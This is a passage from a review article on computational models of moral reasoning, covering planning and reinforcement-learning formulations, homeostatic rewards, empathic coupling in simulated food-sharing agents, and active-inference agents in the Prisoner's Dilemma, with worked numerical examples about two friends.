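# Computational Models of Moral Reasoning Based on Planning and Reinforcement Learning

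## Moral choice as a planning problem

Computational models of moral reasoning are mathematical descriptions, often written as computer programs, of how a person or a machine makes decisions that affect others. One family of these models treats moral choice as planning. An agent, human or artificial, uses an internal model of what its actions lead to, predicts the results of each option and picks the one with the best score. Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward and punishment to choose well over a series of steps. Psychologists use the models to explain human judgment, and computer scientists use them to design artificial agents, although many of those agents only learn from reward and never plan.

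An everyday choice shows what planning involves. Suppose Ruth's friend Sam has written a story that he will read aloud at a public event next week. He asks Ruth what she thinks of it. She thinks it is weak, and can either tell him so or praise it.

### The parts of the problem

To plan her answer, Ruth has to know how things stand, what she could say, how Sam is likely to react and how much each result matters. Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

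- A state is a description of the situation at one moment. Here, Sam has a weak story and a week in which to fix it.
- An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as criticising or praising.
- A transition probability is the chance that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, for example the chance that criticism gets Sam to revise. An agent's own estimate of these chances is its world model.
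- A reward is a number for how good or bad a result is in itself. It can be negative, and it need not be selfish: Sam's embarrassment can count as a loss for Ruth.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.
- A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.
- The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect from it in the long run, including whatever follows.

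In *Computational Social Psychology*, a review of formal models in the field, Cushman distinguishes rewards, which people want for their own sake, from value, which is instrumental. An action has value only insofar as it eventually brings reward. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if something from the past matters morally, such as a promise Ruth made to be frank, the description of the present state has to include it.

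The value of an action follows from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The equation defines the value Q of taking action a in state s as a sum (Σ) over every state s′ ("s prime") that might come next. Each term is the probability T of reaching s′ multiplied by the sum of the reward R for getting there and γ times the value of the best action a′ available from there. Q appears on both sides because the value of acting now depends on the value of acting well later. A planner works through the tree of possible futures until it reaches the end or stops looking. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) gives the equation without discounting, which amounts to setting γ to 1.

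This example applies the equation to invented numbers. Criticism hurts Sam now, a reward of −4, but gives a 70% chance that he revises the story and the reading goes well, a reward of 10. If the reading goes badly, the reward is −5. Praise pleases him now, a reward of 2, but leaves only a 20% chance of a good reading. Next week's expected reward is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 after criticism and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 after praise. With γ at 0.9, criticism has a value of −4 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 0.95 and praise has a value of 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, so Ruth should criticize the story. With γ at 0.5, the values are −1.25 and 1, so she should flatter him. Criticism is the better choice when γ is above 0.8. Two people with the same concern for Sam and the same beliefs about him can therefore disagree about honesty because one of them gives more weight to next week.

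How far ahead the planner looks has a similar effect. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a toy example in which a moderator wants to reduce polarisation among five connected people: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between them. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three, which scores −0.09, against −0.30 for sanctioning the extremists alone. A planner with the same aims that looks ten steps ahead accounts for a delayed backlash and sanctions only the extremists, which scores −0.58, against −0.72 for sanctioning all three.

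A planner can also have good aims and a wrong world model. If Ruth expects Sam's loss from criticism to be 6 instead of 4, the value of criticizing him at γ = 0.9 drops to −1.05 and she praises the story. People seem to make this kind of mistake. In one experiment described in Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, Emma Levine and Taya Cohen asked participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. Honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer than participants had expected. In *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, Le, Chee and colleagues (2025) had 214 couples discuss something each partner wanted the other to change. Greater honesty went with greater well-being and relationship satisfaction, even when the two partners disagreed about how honest the speaker had been. That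 result is a correlation, and the participants raised only topics they were willing to discuss, so it may not hold for the truths people most want to avoid telling.

Real people do not always pick the option with the highest value. Modellers allow for this with the softmax choice rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

The probability P of choosing action a is the exponential of the product of β (beta) and that action's value, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the available actions. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call β the inverse temperature. When β is 0, the choice is random, and when β is large, the agent almost always chooses the action with the highest value. With Ruth's values of 0.95 for criticising the story and 0.2 for the alternative, she criticises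 it 68% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 4.

### Planning and habit

All the choices described so far have been model-based, meaning that the agent uses a world model to predict and evaluate consequences. A model-free agent stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each experience, without predicting consequences. Morris and Cushman illustrate the difference with a driver's route to work. A model-based driver knows that a left turn leads to Cedar Street, which is the fastest way, while a model-free driver has learned only that turning left here is good.

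The update rule that Morris and Cushman use for the model-free learner is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "becomes". The stored value moves part of the way towards the sum of the reward r just received and the stored value of the best next action. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way it moves.

Suppose Ruth often teases Sam about his writing. He always laughs, so teasing has a stored value of 4, while a plain friendly remark has a value of 1. One morning she hears that a publisher has rejected his book. Teasing him today would hurt him and give a reward of −6.

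If Ruth plans, she puts the news into her world model, predicts the −6 and makes the friendly remark instead, before any harm occurs. If she acts from habit, she teases him anyway, because nothing connects the news to the stored 4. With α at 0.2, and assuming nothing follows the joke, the value falls to 4 + 0.2 × (−6 − 4) = 2. That is still more than 1, so she teases him again at their next meeting, and the value falls to 2 + 0.2 × (−6 − 2) = 0.4. She doesn't stop until the third meeting.

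The example assumes that Ruth the planner has heard the news, since with an outdated world model she would have made the same joke. It also assumes that Ruth the habit learner treats this morning as the same state as the earlier ones. If "Sam after a rejection" counts as a new state, she has no stored value for it and must either start from nothing or generalise from similar occasions.

Habit remains useful because planning takes a lot of computation. An agent with ten possible actions at each of five steps faces 100,000 sequences, even before accounting for the several ways each action can turn out, whereas using a stored value takes one lookup. Cushman cites growing evidence that people make planning manageable by looking only a short way ahead or considering only a few options. The boundary between the two systems is not sharp, since even the update rule above uses the estimated value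 of the next action, but the difference in Ruth's behaviour is clear enough to test for in the laboratory, usually with the two-step task. Psychologists have also used the contrast between habit and planning to explain why people hesitate to do harm even when it would bring about the better result.

### What the planner is trying to achieve

The Bellman equation leaves open where the rewards come from, and for moral choice that is most of the question. A general objective, with four terms, covers the main answers in the literature:

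U(a) = N(a) + κ × I(a) + Σ wᵢ × Wᵢ(a) − C(a)

The score U of an action a adds how well it serves the agent's own needs (N), the information it gains (I) weighted by κ (kappa), and, for each other person, the change in their welfare (Wᵢ) weighted by how much the agent values it (wᵢ). A penalty for breaking norms (C) is then subtracted. In a plan with several steps, U replaces the reward R.

All four terms apply to Ruth. She wants to avoid an awkward evening. She is unsure whether Sam wants criticism or encouragement, and she would find out by asking him first. His hurt feelings and his success next week both matter to her in proportion to how much she cares about him. She is also subject to norms against lying and rudeness, which conflict here.

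This form is a way to organise published models, though no single model has it. The models contain only some of the terms and often measure them in different units. A model may also handle a term differently, for example by ruling out forbidden actions altogether instead of penalising them.

*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a situation close to Ruth's, in which a speaker is asked, "How was my poem?" The speaker predicts what the listener will conclude from each possible reply and scores the reply by a weighted sum of three goals: to convey the truth, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as a person who cares about both. The speaker then subtracts a small penalty for longer replies and chooses by softmax. "Information" in this model means what the listener learns, whereas I in the general objective is what the agent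 itself learns. The speaker has a world model but uses it to look only one step ahead, to the listener's reaction.

### Testing a model on people

To test such a model, researchers first use it to assign a probability to every choice that participants could make. They then fit its free parameters (the numbers the theory leaves open, such as β or a welfare weight), usually by finding the values that make people's actual choices most probable. If Ruth criticises Sam's work on three out of four similar occasions, a β of 1 gives that particular sequence of choices a probability of about 0.10, and a β of 4 gives it about 0.04. The best-fitting β is about 1.5. Researchers then fit rival models to the same data and compare them, with a penalty for extra parameters because a more flexible model nearly always fits past data better. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid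 harming others*, for example, describes fitting people's choices with several models, some of which have separate parameters for outcomes that affect oneself and outcomes that affect another person.

Yoon and colleagues tested their model on 202 people. Each participant read twelve scenarios and picked the speaker's most likely reply from eight options, such as "It was terrible" or "It wasn't bad". The scenarios varied in how good the work was and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the work was bad and the speaker wanted both, participants favoured indirect replies such as "It wasn't terrible".

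The researchers compared seven versions of the model, one for each combination of the three goals. The full version accounted for 97% of the variance in the replies. A version without the kindness goal accounted for 96%, but a comparison that adjusted for the models' flexibility favoured the full version by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full version reproduced the strong preference for indirect replies about very bad work. In that version, the fitted weight on making the listener feel good rose from 0.02 when the speaker aimed to inform to 0.31 when the speaker aimed to be kind. Participants chose words for an imaginary speaker whose goals the experimenters had set, so Yoon and colleagues measured how people expect a speaker to balance honesty and kindness, which may differ from how they treat their own friends.

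A good fit can mislead in other ways. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating choices from a model with known parameters to check that the fitting method recovers those parameters, and then simulating the fitted model to see whether it behaves like the participants. They describe a case in which a model that only repeated its earlier choices fitted the data better than one that responded to reward, although it could not reproduce the learning that the experiment was about. Model comparison is also limited to the models that researchers thought to include.

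### How people judge, how to build an agent, and what is right

Researchers use the same equations to address three questions: how people make moral judgments, how to build an artificial agent that makes them, and which choices are right. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A formula can describe behaviour well without describing what produces it. Cushman, drawing on the vision scientist David Marr, distinguishes the ideal solution to a problem from the process that a mind actually runs, and notes that many models in psychology describe only the ideal solution. For example, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits the politeness model to the answers of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using scenarios such as a friend's bad cake. Instructions to be kind or to be informative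 moved the fitted weights in the expected directions, and more sharply than they do in people. Yet nobody had programmed three goals and a softmax rule into these systems. The fitted weights summarise the systems' answers whether or not anything like a weighing of goals happens inside them.

Planning also leaves open the question of what is right, because a planner that predicts consequences is utilitarian only if its objective is to maximise everyone's total welfare. Suppose that one plan changes three people's welfare by +6, +6 and −3 but breaks a promise, while another gives each of them +2 and breaks none. A planner that maximises total welfare picks the first plan, since its total is 9 rather than 6. A planner that maximises the smallest individual change picks the second, and so does one that may not break promises. A planner that gives no weight to these people's welfare is an egoist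 and may pick either.

Kanwal and colleagues similarly write several ethical theories into one planning framework. Utilitarianism becomes a sum, and rule-based ethics becomes a limit on the permitted actions. Contractualism, which asks whether each person could accept a plan, becomes a concern for the worst-off individual, and care ethics gives weight to particular relationships. They call these translations schematic and do not say which values are correct. They also suggest that the theories are strategies for saving computation when agents have limited computing power, so some moral disagreement comes from how people allocate their mental effort. That may be true of some disagreements, but the sum and the worst-off rule rank the two plans above differently however much computing power the planner has.

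## Bodily needs as rewards, for oneself and for others

The example of Ruth and Sam used invented rewards, such as −4 for Sam's hurt feelings, but a real agent's rewards need a source. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this problem the reward paradox. A programmer can give a game-playing agent the game's score as its reward, but an animal gets no score from its environment. It senses the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace and has to work out for itself how good that is.

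Rewards may come from the body's needs. A hungry animal finds food rewarding because food brings its energy back towards the level it needs. Some researchers have extended this idea to helping, proposing that an agent will feed a hungry companion if the agent counts the companion's hunger among its own needs.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an agent's internal state as a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity has a set point, the level that is best for the body. The drive, D, is a number for how far the internal state is from its set point, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

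r = β × (D before − D after)

Here β only sets the scale of the rewards and has nothing to do with the β in the softmax choice rule.

In a simple example, energy is the only need, its set point is 0, and the drive is the square of the distance from that point. With β at 100, a meal that raises energy from −0.5 to −0.4 gives a reward of 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9. The same meal gives only 3 if it raises energy from −0.2 to −0.1, so food is more rewarding to the hungrier agent. A meal that takes energy from 0 to 0.1 gives −1, because overeating also moves energy away from the set point. Experiments on rats fit the predicted effect of hunger, since rats will do more work for food the longer they have gone without it.

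An unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose that the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point and β is 1. An agent that is three units short of food but has enough water gets a reward of 1 from one unit of food, because its drive falls from 3 to 2. If it is also four units short of water, the same food reduces its drive from 5 to about 4.47, so the reward is only about 0.53.

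Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided that it discounts the future. Suppose that the drive starts at D₀, passes through D₁, D₂ and so on, and ends at zero. With β at 1, the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it earns the most by keeping the later drives small. If γ is 1, the last part is zero and every route to the set point earns the same. An agent with a drive of 25 could eat at once and earn 25, or starve until its drive reached 36 and then eat, earning −11 and then 36, which also totals 25. With γ at 0.9, starving first earns only −11 + 0.9 × 36 = 21.4.

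The theory also covers actions that prevent a need from arising. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests they had learned to warm up in advance.

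An agent can either learn from such rewards without planning or use them to plan. In Keramati and Gutkin's model-based version, the agent learns what each action delivers, such as a mouthful of water, and calculates how much that would reduce its drive in its current state. Once it has drunk enough, it can predict that more water would have no value to it, without having to drink any.

### Goals beyond the body

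Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a corresponding system of bodily regulation, and they name social rewards as a future challenge. Juechems and Summerfield propose more broadly that people also form set points for abstract goals, such as financial stability, physical health or moral worth, and find it rewarding to get closer to these set points.

Some evidence comes from *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, in which Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The zoo earned money according to whichever animal it had fewer of. Participants considered both the imbalance in their zoo and the number of animals on offer, and activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance. Because the payment rule made balance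 profitable, the experiment shows that people can track such an imbalance but leaves open whether they have set points for their own goals in life.

The extension also has a circularity problem, because if reward is progress towards a goal, people cannot choose their goals for the reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people may derive complex goals from simpler needs or adopt them from others, but admit they do not know how people compute goals. Moral worth is an especially awkward case because someone who has reached its set point gains nothing from another good deed and, with the squared drive above, would even lose by it. On this account, other people's welfare would matter only for maintaining a self-image.

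### Observing a need and sharing it

A more direct way to make an agent consider others is to let their bodily needs affect its reward. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this in simulations. Their simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step can either eat or pass food to the other, the Partner, which cannot act. Each has an energy level that is High or Low. A High level falls to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

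Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

- With no empathy, it senses only its own energy and only its own drive counts.
- With cognitive empathy, it also observes the Partner's energy, but still only its own drive counts.
- With affective empathy, it cannot observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive adds to its own: D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner). Yoshida and Man call this coupling.
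- With full empathy, it has both the observation and the coupling.

In 20 training runs per condition, Possessors with no empathy or cognitive empathy alone rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Both kinds of coupled Possessor shared food and kept the pair alive for long periods. Those with affective empathy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those with full empathy passed it mainly when the Partner needed it.

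These agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. None of them plans, but the task is simple enough that one can calculate what a planner would do.

Yoshida and Man's formula gives a drive of about 0.05 when an agent is High and 3.00 when it is Low. When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, eating leaves both as they are, for a coupled drive of 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. Passing the food makes the Partner High but gives the Possessor a 10% chance of becoming Low. The Possessor's own expected drive is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.35, and adding half the Partner's drive brings the coupled total to about 0.37. The table gives the expected drive one step ahead for every state, and the action with the lower number is the better choice.

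| Possessor, Partner | Own drive only: eat | Own drive only: pass | Coupled drive: eat | Coupled drive: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| High, Low | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Low, High | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.02 |
| Low, Low | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 3.02 |

A planner that counts only its own drive always eats. Observing the Partner cannot change this, because the planner's score does not depend on what it observes. The Partner's death gives it no reason to share either, because a Possessor that stays High earns a reward of 0 at every step and so loses nothing when the episode ends. The failure of cognitive empathy in this task is therefore a consequence of the set-up more than a discovery about empathy.

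The coupled planner feeds itself when it is hungry and passes food when only the Partner is. It would do so with any coupling weight between 0.1 and 1. The lower limit is the probability that the Possessor loses its own High state by passing. With a weight above 1, the Partner's hunger would count for more than the Possessor's own, and the planner would pass the food even when both were hungry. If it could not see the Partner, it would have to guess the Partner's hunger from the time since the last meal. Looking one step ahead, it would then eat twice, pass once and repeat, which may be why the Possessors with affective empathy fed their Partners indiscriminately. Observing the Partner makes help more efficient if the agent already has a reason to help.

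### Moving, rescuing and reading expressions

Yoshida and Man found the same result in two larger tasks. In one, a row of five positions separates the food from a Partner that cannot move, so the Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. In the other, both agents move around a two-dimensional field, and an accident occasionally leaves one of them too weak to move until the other feeds it. Only the coupled agents learned to help there, although selfish agents might in principle have learned to rescue each other, since either could be the next to have an accident.

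In these experiments, the simulation gave agents exact information about their partners' hunger. Yoshida and Man then replaced this information with an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed formula produces from an agent's energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, and applied what it had learned to the Partner's expressions. In the five-position task, the pair survived for an average of 2,147 steps with affective empathy and up to 2,812 with full empathy, compared with about 350 with cognitive empathy.

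The method works because both agents express hunger in the same way. A Possessor would misread a Partner that expressed it differently. Survival is also an imperfect test of how well the Possessor reads the Partner, because coupled agents with an untrained decoder still survived for 1,125 to 1,628 steps on average, with wide variation between runs. Yoshida and Man suspect that the continuous energy levels in that task play a role, but they have not established the cause.

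Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, take a similar approach in games where, for example, someone has to clean a river so that apples keep growing for everyone. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards and uses the same predictor to judge how others are doing, but it needs a separate social term to act on that judgment. With this term, agents learned to cooperate even in settings where self-interested PPO learners failed. If the others want different things, however, the predictor estimates the reward the observer would get in their place.

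### A planner with visible workings

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing problem with an agent that plans but does not learn. The agent simulates sequences of actions with a hand-written world model and picks the one with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ (lambda) times its partner's shortfall.

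In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it on if λ is higher. Without coupling, the agent ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With λ at 0.95, they end with 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent has 0.25 less energy when it helps.

In a longer task, the agent has to plan ten steps ahead to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. The agent collected the food and ate it when it could only observe its partner, but delivered it at step nine when it was coupled to the partner. Sanyal then disabled the coupling in some runs and gave the coupling a false reading of the partner's energy in others. Either change stopped the agent from helping and left the rest of the planner intact.

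Coupling did not always save the partner. A λ of 0.25 was enough when living and moving used little energy, but when they used more, no value up to 1 was enough in the time available.

### Does coupling explain helping?

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) draws on findings of this kind to argue that care emerges more readily when the self that an agent regulates extends to others. "Emerges" is too strong a word for what happens in these simulations. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

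r = β × (own drive before − after) + 0.5 × β × (partner's drive before − after)

which is the agent's own reward plus half of its partner's. In other words, the designers gave the partner a welfare weight of 0.5. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the work, themselves describe coupling as a hypothetical term in the individual's reward function.

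Sanyal denies that coupling is a relabelled social bonus, because the partner's distress enters the agent's internal state before planning begins and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. Coupling is less direct than such a bonus, since the partner's distress also affects the agent's running estimate of its own energy. But one of the four quantities in the score is the coupled distress, weighted at −0.4, so the score includes −0.4 times the agent's own distress and −0.4λ times its partner's. Helping stops when the coupling is disabled, but this does not settle the matter, because removing an ordinary welfare bonus would also stop it.

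These models build in the motive to help, so they do not explain why an agent should care about another's hunger. Keramati and Gutkin could justify an agent's own drive by showing that it helps keep the agent's body stable. That argument does not apply to the partner's drive, because the agent gives up some of its own energy to help.

Coupling does explain what form the help takes. The agent works out from its partner's needs what would help and how much, so the designer need not list helpful acts. Coupling also suggests a testable mechanism. If people and animals help because they share another's distress, dulling their own capacity for distress should make them help less.

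### Evidence from rats and people

Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, placed rats in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a tube that opens only from outside. Untreated rats learned over repeated sessions to free the cagemate. Rats given midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, freed the cagemate less often but still opened the tube when it held chocolate. This fits the idea that rats help because they share the cagemate's distress.

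The same study also found that the rats with the strongest stress-hormone response to a trapped cagemate later helped the least, whereas under a simple coupled drive they would have the most to gain from helping. Perhaps too much distress interferes with action, but neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal models this effect.

The coupling also seems to depend on who is in trouble. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, most rats freed a trapped rat of a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 freed one of an unfamiliar strain, although alarm calls did not differ. A model-free habit could explain some of the door-opening more simply. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes rats that, after freeing their cagemates, kept opening the tubes just as often when they were empty.

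Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, ran a comparable test on people. They gave 45 participants a fake painkiller, which reduced the pain they felt from electric shocks, and compared them with 45 who received no pill. Participants could squeeze a handgrip to spare another person one to five of six painful shocks. The other person was an actor who received no shocks.

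The placebo group helped less often when the effort would spare the other person only one shock, and squeezed slightly less hard when they did help. They tried just as hard as the others to win money for themselves. Across all participants, those who found it more unpleasant to watch the other person's pain helped somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22), while participants' estimates of the pain's intensity were unrelated to helping (0.01). Finding the pain unpleasant resembles sharing the other person's state, and estimating its intensity resembles observing that state.

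The support is modest. The correlations were exploratory, and the placebo group did not report significantly less unpleasantness than the control group, although the pill was expected to affect helping by reducing unpleasantness. When participants could spare the other person more than one shock, the pill made no significant difference to their choices. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that when the need is great, a strong sense of moral obligation leads people to help whether or not they share much of the pain.

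## The value of finding out

In the food-sharing simulations, agents that shared their partner's hunger helped more efficiently when they could also observe that hunger. People often have to make an effort to find out such things, for example by asking a question. A planner may make the effort because the answer could lead to a better decision, or because it values knowing the answer for its own sake. Neither reason explains why people sometimes prefer not to know how their choices affect others.

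### Information that improves a decision

Suppose Sam's reading went badly and he has stopped answering messages. Ruth thinks he is equally likely to need company or to be busy writing. A visit would take time and effort that she values at 4. It would be worth 10 to Sam if he needs company and nothing if he doesn't. A mutual friend has an opinion about which is true and is right about Sam 80% of the time.

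The value of information, V, is how much better Ruth can expect to do if she hears the friend's opinion before deciding:

V = Σ P(o) × max U(a | o) − max U(a)

The sum covers every observation o she might make, in this case the friend's two possible opinions. Each term is the probability of an opinion times the score of the best action after hearing it. The formula then subtracts the score of the best action without asking.

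Suppose that Ruth gives Sam a welfare weight of 0.6. If she doesn't ask the friend, a visit scores 0.6 × 5 − 4 = −1, so she stays at home and scores 0. If she asks and the friend thinks that Sam needs company, the chance that he does rises to 80% and a visit scores 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8, so she visits. If the friend thinks that Sam is busy, a visit scores −2.8, so she stays at home. The two opinions are equally likely, so V is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and Ruth should ask unless asking lowers her score by more than 0.4.

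This value depends on how much she cares about Sam. With a welfare weight below 0.5 she would stay at home whatever the friend thought, and with a weight above 2 she would visit regardless, so in both cases the opinion is worth nothing to her. Its value can't be negative, because a planner of this kind can always ignore the opinion and do what it would have done anyway.

### Information valued for itself

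Information gain measures how much an agent learns, whether or not the knowledge is useful. It starts from entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

I = H(before) − Σ P(o) × H(after o)

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and entropy is measured in bits. Ruth's 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit. After she hears either opinion from the friend, her belief is 80/20, which has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The information gain is therefore about 0.28 bits. It is the same for any welfare weight, so someone who cares nothing for Sam would learn as much from the friend as Ruth would.

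In the general objective, κ converts bits into units of reward. With κ at 1, an agent with no concern for Sam would still ask about him if asking reduced its reward by less than 0.28. A planner that evaluates the plan "ask, then decide" already counts the reward from a better decision, so the objective needs no extra term for information that improves a decision. The term is useful when the planner does not look far enough ahead to reach the decisions that the information would improve, or when the model describes someone who simply likes to know.

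### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which a single quantity covers both preferences and curiosity. The agent has a world model and uncertain beliefs about the present state. For each plan, it predicts what it would observe and calculates the expected free energy, G:

G = −Σ P(o) × ln P*(o) − I

P(o) is the probability of an observation under the plan. P*(o) expresses how much the agent likes that observation as if it were a probability, with higher values for observations it likes more. The first part of G is large when the plan leads to outcomes the agent dislikes. The second part subtracts the expected information gain. The agent usually chooses a plan by applying softmax to −G, so plans with lower G are more likely to be chosen. Preferences can cover anything the agent might observe, from a full stomach to compliance with a legal norm.

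Suppose that asking the friend carries a 10% risk of an awkward conversation and that Ruth prefers a pleasant evening to an awkward one by 3 to 1, so her P* values are 0.75 and 0.25. G uses natural logarithms, so the information gain of 0.28 bits becomes about 0.19 nats. If she doesn't ask, G is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If she asks, the preference part rises to 0.40, but subtracting the information gain brings G down to 0.20, so she asks. With a preference of 9 to 1, G is 0.13 if she asks and 0.11 if she doesn't, so she is slightly more likely not to ask.

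An agent with a curiosity bonus adds the bonus to its reward, scaled by a weight κ that the designer picks. In active inference, the value of preferred outcomes and the value of information both follow from one formula, which has no κ. The designer still influences the balance between them, because stating Ruth's preference as 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 had the same effect as lowering κ. The two approaches therefore differ less in practice than in theory.

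### Predicting a partner and caring about the partner

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated agents that learn about each other while playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

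Each agent scores its actions by

G = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

where G(self) and G(other) are the two players' expected payoffs with the sign reversed. The empathy parameter λ runs from 0, for an agent that considers only its own payoff, to 1, for an agent that considers only its partner's. It corresponds to a welfare weight of λ / (1 − λ), so an agent with a λ of 0.5 gives both players equal weight. The experimenters fix λ in advance, and it does not change during play.

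An agent predicts its partner's moves by keeping many hypotheses about the partner's general tendency to cooperate, tendency to reciprocate, consistency and λ. After each round, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the partner's move. When the hypotheses conflict, it relies more on a simpler prediction based on the partner's payoffs and the history of play. The score also includes the information that the agent expects to gain about its partner's λ. Albarracin and colleagues did not test the effect of this information term on its own.

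Without the information term, and looking only one round ahead, the advantage of cooperating over defecting works out at

5λ − 1 − q

where q is the probability that the partner will cooperate. When λ is 0, this is negative for every q. Better prediction changes the estimate of q but can never make cooperation the better choice. The simulations agree: over 100 rounds, pairs of selfish agents never both cooperated, whether or not they learned about each other. Pairs with a λ of 0.6 that used the same learning method both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

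Learning did help when the agents cared moderately about each other. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ.

| λ of both agents | Without learning about the partner | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

When only one agent had empathy (a λ of 0.6), it kept cooperating while its selfish partner kept defecting, and it earned about 5 points less per round than the partner, the largest gap possible. Against a partner that always defected, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated. The agent cannot withdraw its concern in this model, and Albarracin and colleagues suggest making λ depend on what the agent learns about its partner.

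A λ of 0.6 gives the partner's payoff one and a half times the weight of the agent's own, but the formula implies that an agent with much less empathy would also be exploitable. With any λ above 0.2, the agent should cooperate with a partner who is certain to defect. With a λ of 0.3, it should even cooperate with likely defectors and defect against likely cooperators, because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. The agent weighs only payoffs, not fairness or desert, so it does the opposite of what most people would call reciprocity.

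Albarracin and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agents planned. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead, because it could then foresee that defecting would bring a defection in return. When its partner was a one-step planner with the same λ, looking three rounds ahead instead of one reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1%. Such partners hardly responded to the agent's previous move, so the agent gained little by cooperating.

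This result limits the conclusion about selfish agents, which all looked only one round ahead in the main comparison. Suppose a selfish agent knows that its partner plays tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. Over two rounds, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. An agent that chose the best two-round plan anew each round would keep cooperating and postponing its defection. An agent that predicts accurately and plans ahead can therefore cooperate without concern for its partner, provided the partner reciprocates. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation that they attribute to λ.

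### Do people seek information this way?

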